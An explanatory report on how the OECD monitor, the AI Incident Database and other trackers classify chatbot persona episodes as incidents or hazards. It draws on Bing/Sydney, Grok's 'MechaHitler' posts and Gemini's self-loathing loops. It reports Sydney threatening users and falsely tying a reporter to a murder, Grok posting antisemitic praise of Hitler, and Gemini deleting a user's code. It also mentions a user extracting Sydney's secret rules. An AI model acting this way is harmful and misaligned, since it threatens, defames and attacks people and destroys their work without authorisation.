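# How severity scores and the incident-or-hazard distinction treat chatbot persona episodes

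## Three persona episodes and the records that rate them

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from everything written so far. A model trained on a large share of the internet can continue almost any kind of text, including a villain's monologue, so developers train it further on ratings of its answers, rewarding politeness and penalising abuse. They also put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. When this works, the chatbot has a persona, which is a recognisable character with a name, a tone and some things it won't do.

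A persona episode is a stretch of output in which a chatbot departs markedly from its intended character, for example by threatening users or adopting a hateful identity. A factual error in the chatbot's usual tone, such as a wrong football score, doesn't count. The term describes a change in the text, whatever the cause, and doesn't imply that the chatbot has a hidden self. Some cases are hard to classify because users often push the chatbot out of character, and one that plays a villain on request is arguably behaving as intended.

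Chatbot persona episodes predate the current technology. In 2016, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Twitter users took less than 24 hours to bait Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Public databases now log events like this alongside self-driving car crashes and disinformation campaigns, and some grade them by severity. Persona episodes are unusual among these events because they can attract a lot of press but mostly cause offence, fright and embarrassment.

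### Sydney, February 2023

In early February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine to people on a waitlist. Its chat mode ran on technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft's internal code name for it was Sydney, which the chatbot had instructions not to disclose. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal the name and what looked like its rules, and posted a screenshot. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, the reply listed his public details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded his screen as the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and then deleted the words.

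The chatbot generated insults about the looks of Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Its output also included a claim of evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s, according to NBC DFW.

The fullest record comes from *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who published the transcript of a two-hour chat from the night of 14 February. Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self" and asked the chatbot to describe its own, as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive, then wrote about hacking and propaganda. When the text reached engineered viruses and stolen nuclear codes, a safety filter appeared to delete it. After about an hour, the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared love for Roose and insisted that Roose's marriage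 was unhappy. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, with links, and then went back to declaring love.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft wrote that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A follow-up post with the same title, *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A few days later Microsoft wrote of "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had told Roose much the same and admitted he did not know why the chatbot had expressed dark wishes or professed love.

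This account is incomplete. Fortune (2023) reported that, months before Roose's conversation, an earlier version of the chatbot had sent a user in India, surnamed Gupta, hostile messages such as "You are irrelevant and doomed." The lab may well have missed the problem, but Gupta had posted a complaint about it on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022.

The cap did not prevent later episodes. In early 2024, a user who claimed to have PTSD asked Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot, to leave out emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Fortune (2024) reported that Copilot kept using them and told the user, "I don't care if you live or die." Microsoft blamed such replies on deliberate attempts to bypass its safety filters.

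### Grok, July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceX Super Intelligence). It replies publicly from its own account on the social network X, so its audience is far larger than a Bing chat's single user.

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that over the same holiday weekend xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, in reply to posts about deadly floods in Texas, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and endorsed Holocaust-like violence. It called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked users with traditionally Jewish surnames. X users and the Anti-Defamation League, a group that fights antisemitism, complained. xAI deleted posts and paused Grok's replies that evening.

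On 9 July xAI's owner, Musk, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts much of the responsibility on users. xAI gave a longer explanation on 12 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the episode to a code update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought back obsolete instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers had run ablations, altering or removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines they blamed. Among them were a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and an instruction to match the tone of a post in the reply. The second is close to what Microsoft had said about Bing two years earlier.

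Musk gave yet another account the same day. In a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying model. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that a stray code update was to blame. If Musk was right, deleting the old instructions removed a trigger but left the bad material in the underlying model.

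xAI did remove them. It also said it had reworked the surrounding system, and it published the new system prompt. It had published a prompt before: in May 2025, after Grok kept raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and made the instructions public, Michigan Public reports. Publication did not prevent July, though it did let outsiders see what had changed just beforehand. The "politically incorrect" instruction also came out after the Hitler posts. xAI put it back on 15 July.

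### Gemini, summer 2025

Google's episode unfolded more slowly and drew far less attention. Between June and early August 2025, people using the Gemini chatbot, often for programming, posted screenshots of it failing at a task and then berating itself. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes a message in which Gemini wrote "I quit", said it was deleting the entire project and recommended a more competent assistant. Business Insider quoted another in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer.

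Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, replied on 7 August that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said it had made interim updates while working on a full fix, according to Windows Central. A looping bug explains why Gemini repeated itself but not why it insulted itself, since a model can get stuck on a line of code just as easily. Kilpatrick's post gave no further detail.

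### What harm the reports document

Offence is the easiest harm to establish, and Grok caused most of it. Its posts were public and named a group of people as targets, and complaints led to deletions.

There is some first-hand testimony of fright, but not much. Roose knew how such models work, and said so, but still had trouble sleeping after the conversation. O'Brien was "floored" by the hostility, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, despite also knowing that the chatbot could not think or feel. Von Hagen, who received a threat, was scared about the long term, but told TIME he did not feel at personal risk, because the tool could do so little.

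Reputational damage can fall on the company behind a chatbot or on a person the chatbot makes claims about. Microsoft, Google and xAI all had an embarrassing few weeks. O'Brien was accused of murder, which could have seriously damaged his reputation if the chatbot had repeated it to strangers, but the accusation became public because journalists reported it as a malfunction. With Grok, headlines paired the deleted posts with the resignation of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. The timing is established, but it is only an inference that the posts caused her to resign.

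Only the Grok case has reported legal or official consequences. Türkiye and Poland took action against the chatbot, according to an Australian ABC report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*. However, they objected to its offensive comments about politicians and religious beliefs, not its praise of Hitler.

None of the accounts of the three episodes describes physical harm or a diagnosed psychological injury. The 2024 Copilot exchange comes closest, because the user claimed to have a condition that such replies could plausibly make worse. But that user did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions, and nobody has shown what effect the replies had. The only tangible loss was in the June episode, which looks the least serious of the three. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* reports that Gemini deleted the code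 files it had created, though the evidence is one user's screenshot.

### The three trackers

The Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms and near harms. People submit reports, mostly news stories, and human editors group them into numbered incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 750 incidents. The collection appears to have at least doubled since then, because the MIT tracker draws 1,600 incidents from it.

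The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, whose first phase began in 2023. Software collects events from the international press and labels each as an incident or a hazard. The OECD uses "incident" for an event that caused harm and "hazard" for one that plausibly could. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the growth in reported incidents as exponential but gives no total. Individual entries, such as OECD's *Bing Chat Exploited to Distribute Malware and Bypass CAPTCHA Safeguards* (2023), carry an AI-written summary and a warning not to report them as the organisation's official views.

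The third tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, collects no reports of its own. It uses a language model to sort AIID reports by type of risk and rate how severe the harm was. Its makers have spot-checked the results but have not completed a systematic validation study, and they advise treating patterns in the data as indicative. Agreement between the AIID and the MIT tracker about an episode is therefore weak corroboration, because both rely on the same articles.

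The records of the three episodes show some of the difficulty in classifying them. Editors at the AI Incident Database split the Sydney episode into two entries. *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users* lists von Hagen, Lazar and other users among those allegedly harmed, together with Microsoft and OpenAI. *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users* covers Roose's conversation and lists only Microsoft as a harmed party. A machine classification shown on the same pages puts the threats under exposure to toxic content and the Roose conversation under overreliance and unsafe use. It also puts Grok's posts under toxic content. Gemini's self-abuse, recorded in *Google Gemini Reportedly Exhibits Repetitive Self-Deprecating Responses Attributed to Bug*, is classified as lack of capability or robustness, which fits Google's account of a bug fairly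 well.

Coverage is also uneven. The AIID attaches 34 reports to the Grok entry and 3 to the Gemini entry, though only the Gemini episode involved lost files.

### Three different questions

How much harm an event did, how much it could have done, and what it reveals about the system are separate questions, and the answers can differ widely. In the Gemini case, a user lost some code that the chatbot had written, which is minor. How much worse it could have been depends on what else Gemini had permission to delete. If the screenshot is accurate, the case also reveals that a model generated text about giving up and destroying its work, and then destroyed it. That would be worth knowing even if the user had kept a backup and Gemini could have deleted nothing else.

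The gap is wider still with Sydney. Roose pointed out that the chatbot could talk about hacking but had no means of doing it, which is a good reason to rate both the harm and the immediate danger as low. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, nonetheless told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot". Leahy was concerned about the kind of system Microsoft had built, one that threatened its users for reasons its makers did not understand, and about what a more capable system of that kind might do. Leahy did not claim that anyone had been harmed. Microsoft explained the behavior differently, citing a confused model and overlong chats, but neither explanation depends on how the conversation affected Roose.

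## What makes an episode an incident, a hazard or neither

Leahy's "warning shot" is close to what safety engineers call a hazard, something that has hurt nobody yet but could. The OECD's terms for AI failures also separate actual harm from potential harm. Perset and Aranda (2024) defined these terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws and about a year of meetings with an expert group. They called the definitions preliminary, but the OECD's monitor still uses them, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor also has a third category, "unrelated", for news that describes neither an incident nor a hazard.

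For an AI incident, the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one or more of four harms:

- (a) injury to a person or group, or harm to their health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
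- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is a circumstance, event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and so to any harm on the same list.

Three further labels cover more severe cases. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. A serious AI hazard, the only upper tier for potential harm, could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda left "serious" undefined because it depends heavily on context and each jurisdiction may judge it differently.

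The scale also has no minimum. An injury as small as a cut finger is enough for an ordinary incident. For persona episodes, this matters more than the upper tiers, because the harms in these episodes, if they are harms, are nearly all small.

### The notes that decide persona cases

The list of four harms doesn't mention threats, hate speech or embarrassment. Perset and Aranda cover these in their notes to the definitions, and the notes resolve more persona cases than the definitions do.

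Psychological harm and harm to mental health belong under (a), as harm to health. Reputational harm to an individual belongs under (c), along with hate speech and misinformation, but these count only "in relation to a breach of fundamental rights". Reputational harm to an organisation belongs under (d), as harm to property, along with financial loss. So if a chatbot smears a reporter and humiliates its own maker, only the reporter's reputational harm has to relate to a breach of fundamental rights to count.

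"Use" includes use outside a system's intended purpose and intentional or unintentional misuse. Musk complained that Grok was too compliant to user prompts, which may explain the episode but doesn't exclude it from the definition.

Near misses count as hazards. So do elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a hazard can exist before any incident occurs. The obsolete instructions that xAI's code update brought back on 7 July 2025 were arguably a hazard from the moment they went live, before Grok posted about Hitler. Small incidents can accumulate into a serious incident, and small hazards into a serious hazard. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" partly to allow for this.

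They gave no order in which to apply all this. One order that respects their wording is:

1. Identify the event and the AI system's part in it. If no AI system contributed, even indirectly, the answer is neither.
2. Go through the four harms, with the notes, and ask whether any of them has already happened. If so, the event is an incident.
3. For an incident, ask whether the harm was serious, and if it was, whether it strained a community's ability to cope. That gives a serious incident or a disaster.
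4. If no listed harm has happened, ask whether one plausibly could have, or still could. If so, the event is a hazard, or a serious hazard where the plausible harm is serious. If not, it is neither.
5. If the episode belongs to a run of similar ones, ask the same questions of the whole run.

### Sydney

Sydney passes the first step easily. Roose coaxed the chatbot towards its "shadow self", but an odd use is still a use.

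There is little evidence for step two. Under health, it consists of Roose's bad night and von Hagen's worry about the long term, with no diagnosed injury. Under rights, it is the false claim that evidence tied O'Brien to a murder. Other people learned of that claim from news stories about a malfunction, which weakens the case that it harmed O'Brien's reputation. Under property, a literal reader can count Microsoft's own embarrassment.

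A reader who counts none of these moves on to step four, where the answer is fairly clearly yes. A chatbot that threatens people in long private conversations could plausibly injure someone more vulnerable than the columnist. One that falsely tells a person they committed a crime could repeat the claim to that person's employer. The threats to hack and blackmail add less, since the chatbot had no means of carrying them out. Sydney is therefore a hazard, and is an incident only if fright or Microsoft's embarrassment counts as harm.

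### Grok

Of the three episodes, Grok's has the best claim to be an incident. The posts were public, and they were hate speech in any ordinary sense of the term. Whether they led to a breach of fundamental rights can be disputed, because countries differ over how much hateful speech the law forbids, and the OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards it wants to address. Even without such a breach, the episode could still qualify under (d) as harm to a community. Perset and Aranda use "community" for people who share a characteristic as well as for people who share a place, so a public attack on Jews as a group is a reasonable candidate.

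It is harder to say whether this was a serious incident. The posts endorsed Holocaust-like violence in front of a very large audience, but xAI started deleting them the same day, and nobody has documented an assault or a lasting loss resulting from them. "Incident" seems more accurate than "serious incident", but confidence is low because there is no agreed measure of a serious rights violation.

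This incident also involved a hazard. The Anti-Defamation League warned on X that the posts would "amplify and encourage" antisemitism that was already surging there. Step two doesn't cover this prediction of further harm, because the procedure labels an event that has already done harm an incident without assessing what else it might do. The OECD's later reporting form can record both. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) made severity one of seven mandatory fields, with hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster as the main options, and let the reporter select more than one. Someone filing the Grok episode could select "incident" for the hate speech and "serious hazard" for the violence it might encourage.

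### Gemini

Gemini's case has two parts. The first is the self-abuse that made the headlines, and there is no record of it harming anyone. The four harms concern people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities and the environment, so insults that a chatbot directs at itself fall outside all of them. The people who posted the screenshots were mostly trying to get code to work, though a distressed user might take a stream of self-loathing badly. If looping text were all that had happened, "neither" would be a defensible answer.

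The classification depends on the deleted files, the least publicised detail of the episode. If the one user's screenshot is accurate, Gemini destroyed code it had produced for that user, which is harm to property, however slight. Because there is no minimum level of harm, the episode counts as an incident. A reader who thinks that files a chatbot made minutes earlier are hardly property would call it a hazard instead, since the same behaviour in a folder of irreplaceable work could plausibly cause a real loss.

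### Repeated episodes

The fifth step matters most for Grok, which raised false claims of "white genocide" in May 2025 and produced another batch of offensive posts in March 2026. Each might be a modest incident. Whether they add up to a serious one is unclear, because the OECD definitions allow for accumulation but give no rule for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unresolved whether repeat occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many.

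The AIID's partial answer is the "variant", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. A variant is an incident that involves the same system as a known one, with the same causes and similar harms. It shares the original's number so that editors don't have to process each event from scratch. The dozens of screenshots that a looping chatbot can generate fit this definition well, but adding variants doesn't raise the severity of the original incident.

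### Fright and offence

Perset and Aranda didn't define psychological harm, and noted only that it can be harder to assess and quantify than physical harm. The text gives decent grounds for counting fright as psychological harm. Their note lists psychological harms alongside harms to mental health, which suggests that psychological harm is broader than mental illness. There is also a separate tier for serious incidents, which implies that lesser harm to health is enough for an ordinary one. But both phrases still come under health, and one bad night after an eerie conversation, like one after a horror film, isn't a health problem.

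It seems better not to count ordinary fright as an incident, mainly because without a clear threshold, every unpleasant answer that upset somebody would qualify. But fright is useful evidence for the hazard label. A reply that unsettled a columnist who knew how language models work could plausibly harm a user in a mental health crisis more. The nearest real example is the 2024 Copilot exchange with a user who claimed to have PTSD.

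Even people who agree on the rule may struggle to apply it. To tell an incident from a hazard, they must know whether harm definitely occurred or there was only some chance of it. Paeth and colleagues wrote that this is inherently difficult for intangible harms, a lesson they drew from a harm taxonomy that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed for the AIID.

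Offence is easier to classify, at least on the wording. Hate speech counts in relation to a breach of fundamental rights, so offence without such a breach should not count. Bing's insults about O'Brien's looks were nasty, but it is hard to name a right that they violated. "Harm to communities", however, doesn't require a breach of rights, and nobody has said how upset a community must be to count as harmed. The monitor also seems to apply the definition loosely. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026) treats Grok's posts about the Hillsborough and Heysel stadium disasters as directly causing harm, and mentions public outrage, government condemnation and formal complaints from Liverpool FC. Some of those posts were racist, so a strict rights test might have given the same result, but outrage and complaints don't establish a breach of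 rights. CSET avoids the difficulty by listing "detrimental content" as its own category of harm.

### A company's own embarrassment

On a literal reading of the OECD text, an episode that only embarrasses the chatbot's developer is an incident. Reputational harm to organisations counts as harm to property, which is enough to make an episode an incident, and there is no exception for the organisation that built the system. This doesn't look like an oversight, because in an annex on types of harm, Perset and Aranda connect reputational harm with standards on business risk, which cover an organisation's standing and public trust in it. AIID editors took the same approach in at least one case, naming Microsoft as the only harmed party in their entry on Roose's conversation.

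The literal reading is circular. A chatbot says something strange, newspapers report it, the coverage embarrasses the company, and the embarrassment makes the remark an incident. Any episode that a news-based monitor can detect would then qualify, because the monitor detects episodes through news coverage. The label would also put two weeks of bad press for Microsoft in the same class as a wrongful arrest.

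A sensible restriction would be to require a documented loss, such as a cancelled contract, or damage to an organisation other than the one responsible. The OECD paper requires neither, so all three persona episodes count as incidents. If the restriction applied, Sydney would be a hazard, Grok would still be an incident because of the people it attacked, and Gemini's classification would depend on the deleted files.

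### How far "plausibly" stretches

An event is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The definition sets no minimum probability, time limit or maximum number of steps between the event and the harm. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but the hazard definition doesn't require an estimate of either.

This causes little difficulty when the causal chain is short. A threatening chatbot can traumatise a user in one step. Grok's posts could lead to an antisemitic assault only if a reader were persuaded and then acted, but other propaganda has led people to do this. Sydney's talk of stolen nuclear codes could not have led to an actual theft in 2023, because the chatbot could do little except search and write.

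Leahy's concern is the hard case because it was about a more capable system of the same kind. If the hazard is the event, meaning the conversations of February 2023, the concern falls outside the definition, because those conversations were never going to cause a future system to hurt anyone. But the OECD note on design, training and operating context also allows the hazard to be the way Microsoft and OpenAI trained and deployed the model. On that reading, the conversations are evidence of a hazard that existed before them and may have outlasted them, since a later system could inherit the same flaw. Both readings fit the text. The training-based one is more useful for preventing the next failure, but it requires knowing something about the cause, and even Microsoft could explain Sydney only in part.

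### The same case, three labels

Careful readers could classify von Hagen's exchange as an incident, a hazard or neither. Someone who reads "psychological harms" broadly will count his fear about the long term as a small harm to health, which makes the exchange an incident. Someone who reads the phrase narrowly will call it a hazard, because von Hagen felt no personal risk but the same message could injure a more vulnerable person. A reader could even defend "neither", because von Hagen had gone looking for the chatbot's hidden rules, the chatbot had no way to act against him, and the most likely result was the interview with TIME that followed.

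None of these readers has misread the definitions. They differ over what psychological harm is and over which potential victim to imagine, and the OECD text is silent on both. (It is also untidy in one place. An annex uses "harm" as an umbrella term for both risk and actual harm, which would abolish the difference between incidents and hazards if anyone carried it back into the definitions.)

CSET's experience suggests that better instructions would reduce such disagreements but not end them. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and annotation process to get annotators to agree. Paeth and colleagues reported that this reduced the variation between annotators but couldn't remove it, in part because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

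### The AIID and AIAAIC definitions

The AIID classifies cases differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is enough because the database records what sources claim without ruling on whether they are right. Near misses count as incidents, as injuries do. Harm that has yet to occur or be detected is classed separately as an issue. One report the AIID has used to explain the difference describes altered street signs that can fool machine-learning systems. It wasn't an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Under the OECD definitions it would be a hazard.

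The guide counts an event as a near harm only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the event is a near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. Bing's passage about engineered viruses and nuclear codes meets neither condition, since it could not readily have harmed anyone and a built-in filter apparently deleted it. The OECD's note on near misses contains no rule about safeguards.

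Atherton and McGregor also have a rule for chatbots that counts against most persona episodes. A harmful reply isn't automatically an incident "merely because it is false or offensive". Editors should look for something more, such as reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction, an unauthorised action or psychological injury. Roose's two hours might qualify as repeated harmful interaction, and Gemini's deletion of files as an unauthorised action, but Gemini's insults to itself would not qualify. Under the guide, editors should state the harm in an entry's title, yet the title of the AIID's Gemini entry includes the insults and not the lost files. This is a sign of a loose boundary more than of a mistake, because the guide's rules are defaults that editors may depart from, and the current version dates from October 2026, more than a year after the episode.

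A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, uses a broader definition. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as covering sudden events that have become public and amount to some kind of disruption, loss or crisis, whether the harm is actual or potential. Sydney and Grok easily qualify because both were public relations crises, and Gemini probably qualifies as a disruption. Gupta's hostile exchange with an early version of the Bing chatbot, which stayed on a support forum for months, is a weaker candidate, although the messages were just as unpleasant.

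The table shows where the three definitions diverge. For AIAAIC it assumes that the event was sudden, public and disruptive.

| What happened | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event caused a recognised harm | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| An event nearly caused harm, and a bystander stopped it | Hazard | Incident | Incident |
| An event nearly caused harm, and a built-in safeguard stopped it | Hazard | Usually not an incident | Incident |
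| A known weakness, with no event so far | Hazard | Issue | Not an incident |

### Reasons for a narrow or a broad definition

The best argument for a narrow definition is that it makes counting possible. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) takes its model from epidemiology, which relies on standard case definitions because nobody can track an outbreak if every hospital defines infection differently. Raw totals of AI incidents already depend on how readily people report failures and how widely they use the systems, as well as how often the systems do harm. News-based databases also over-represent acute, dramatic events relative to slow, diffuse ones. Persona episodes are among the most dramatic software failures, so counting all of them as incidents would make that bias worse.

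Definitions also matter because they can determine what a company is legally required to report. Sidhu and colleagues therefore argue that conflicting definitions cause friction between jurisdictions, while several ways of classifying harms can exist side by side. Each new incident also takes editors' time, and McGregor and colleagues warned that manually processing every discrete event would quickly overwhelm the editors.

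The argument for a broad definition is that waiting for harm wastes information. McGregor and colleagues compared AI issues to entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, a public list of known security flaws. An engineer who learns of a flaw in web server software can fix it before anyone steals data. Before the AIID had a class for issues, it held back at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians because no misidentification had come to light. Its editors could have classed the surveillance itself as a privacy violation, and therefore a harm, but that would have been contentious. Editors face a similar choice with a chatbot's threats, which they can treat as a harm in themselves or as a sign of harm to come.

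Breadth may also encourage disclosure, because a company might be more willing to file a report in a category that doesn't require it to concede that an incident took place. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers have little reason to admit problems, since doing so exposes them to legal, financial and reputational trouble, and that the public therefore remains uninformed. The taxonomy draws on AIAAIC's records, and its intended readers include campaigners and ordinary citizens, who may care about a frightening chatbot whether or not anyone can prove an injury. The widest proposal that Paeth and colleagues mention would drop harm from the test and record "algorithmic troubles", meaning events that provoke anxiety or concern about how an algorithmic system works, and Sydney would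 be a clear example.

The OECD's pair of labels is a compromise between these positions, and a reasonable one for persona episodes. The OECD can record Sydney as a hazard without claiming that the chatbot injured anyone. But the "hazard" label then covers things as different as an eerie conversation, a near collision and an unexploited software flaw.

The rest of the field hasn't adopted it either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues planned to harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but the October 2026 guide still calls them issues. Renaming them wouldn't be enough, because a near miss can be an incident in the AIID and a hazard at the OECD. The two collections' incident totals therefore aren't directly comparable.

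## How the OECD monitor labels events in practice

The OECD's monitor uses language models to apply the definitions to thousands of events a year. The models work only from news coverage, so a label depends on how journalists reported the event as well as on what the chatbot did. The OECD's method page describes each step and mentions no human check on individual entries.

### From news story to entry

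The OECD has used its current method since November 2024 and is gradually applying it to older entries. The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a news-tracking platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes only events tagged with an AI concept, such as generative AI or facial recognition, which leaves about 1,000 a day.

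Two OpenAI models sort these events using the summary that Event Registry supplies. GPT-4o mini first filters out events that seem unrelated to AI incidents and hazards, and GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated. GPT-4o mini could easily filter out a persona episode before any model has processed a full article, for example if the summary describes a chatbot's outburst as a funny glitch.

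Next, the models classify each article in the same two steps, this time from its text. The event then takes the most common label among its articles, which can replace its first label. In the OECD's example, an event with three articles starts as an incident, the models classify two of the articles as hazards, and the event becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as an incident or a hazard, the event becomes "unrelated".

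The OECD doesn't explain how to apply this rule when labels tie or when some articles are unrelated. For example, if an event has three unrelated articles and one that describes an incident, the most common label is "unrelated", but the OECD uses that label only for events in which no article qualifies.

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, then writes the title and summary and fills in the other fields, including harm type and severity. It uses only three articles, each from a different outlet, selected by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The majority rule does not apply to these fields, so an event's label can be based on twenty articles and its harm type on only three.

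The last step checks for duplicates. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing entries whose lists are most similar, and passes those entries to o3-mini, which determines whether any of them belongs with the new event.

The process runs daily on events from one to four days earlier. The monitor keeps adding articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The summary and other fields date from when the entry first went up. This works better for a car crash, where the basic facts come out quickly, than for a persona episode, where the explanation can take longer. xAI, for example, explained Grok's posts about Hitler four days after they appeared.

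### Whether the method has changed

The OECD's method page had the same text on 2 December 2026 as in its September 2025 version. But by late September 2026, the reasons published in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* referred to two classes that are not on the method page, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The first appears to mean context or follow-up that involves no new harm.

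The page also gives conflicting figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor held about 17,930 entries by late September 2026. An outsider can't tell whether a rise or fall in new entries reflects actual events or an undocumented change in the sorting. It is also uncertain whether the OECD still uses the models it names.

### Five articles about one outburst

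Under the majority rule, an event's label depends heavily on how the press covers it, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it knows where she lives and will make her sorry. She is frightened, sleeps badly and posts screenshots. Event Registry's summary mentions her fear, so GPT-4o labels the event an incident. Five outlets cover the story.

| Article | What the journalist stresses | Likely label |
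| --- | --- | --- |
| Local newspaper | The user's fear and her bad night | Incident |
| Technology site | The screenshots and the user's account of panicking | Incident |
| National newspaper | A psychologist's warning that such a message could harm a teenager in crisis | Hazard |
| Business magazine | The company's fix and the chance that the fault will return | Hazard |
| Opinion column | What a more powerful chatbot might do | Hazard |

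Three of the five articles are labeled hazards and two are labeled incidents, so the event becomes a hazard. All five may be accurate, and all are consistent with the user having been frightened. If the national newspaper had described her sleepless night before quoting the psychologist, the event would probably have been labeled an incident, even though nothing about the chatbot or the user would have been different.

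The harm type wouldn't show whether anyone had been harmed either, because the monitor also fills in that field for hazards. An entry from September 2026 on United Nations negotiations about autonomous weapons lists death as a harm type, although the event is a hazard and the entry reports no deaths. In the invented case, "psychological" could therefore mean that the user had been hurt or that somebody else might be.

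The labels on real entries also depend on how each article frames the event. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) groups many articles from early July 2025, each with its own label and reason. Several cover Grok's posts blaming Donald Trump and Elon Musk for deaths in the Texas floods. The models labeled The Inquisitr's version an incident, citing harm to communities from misinformation, but labeled the Breitbart and Daily Beast versions complementary information. They labeled a NewsBytes article about Grok's political bias a hazard because it described no harm that had already happened.

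Republished stories could distort the count further. A TechCrunch headline about Grok's remarks on Democrats and "Jewish executives" also appears in the entry under Yahoo! Finance, RocketNews and Democratic Underground, and each copy has its own incident label. The OECD does not describe a step for removing duplicates. If every copy counts, a widely syndicated story can outweigh several pieces of original reporting.

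### One field for two questions

The OECD also has a form for people to fill in. To build their 2025 reporting framework, Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, the AI Incident Database and the monitor itself. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources, then added 19 that supplied details the 10 lacked.

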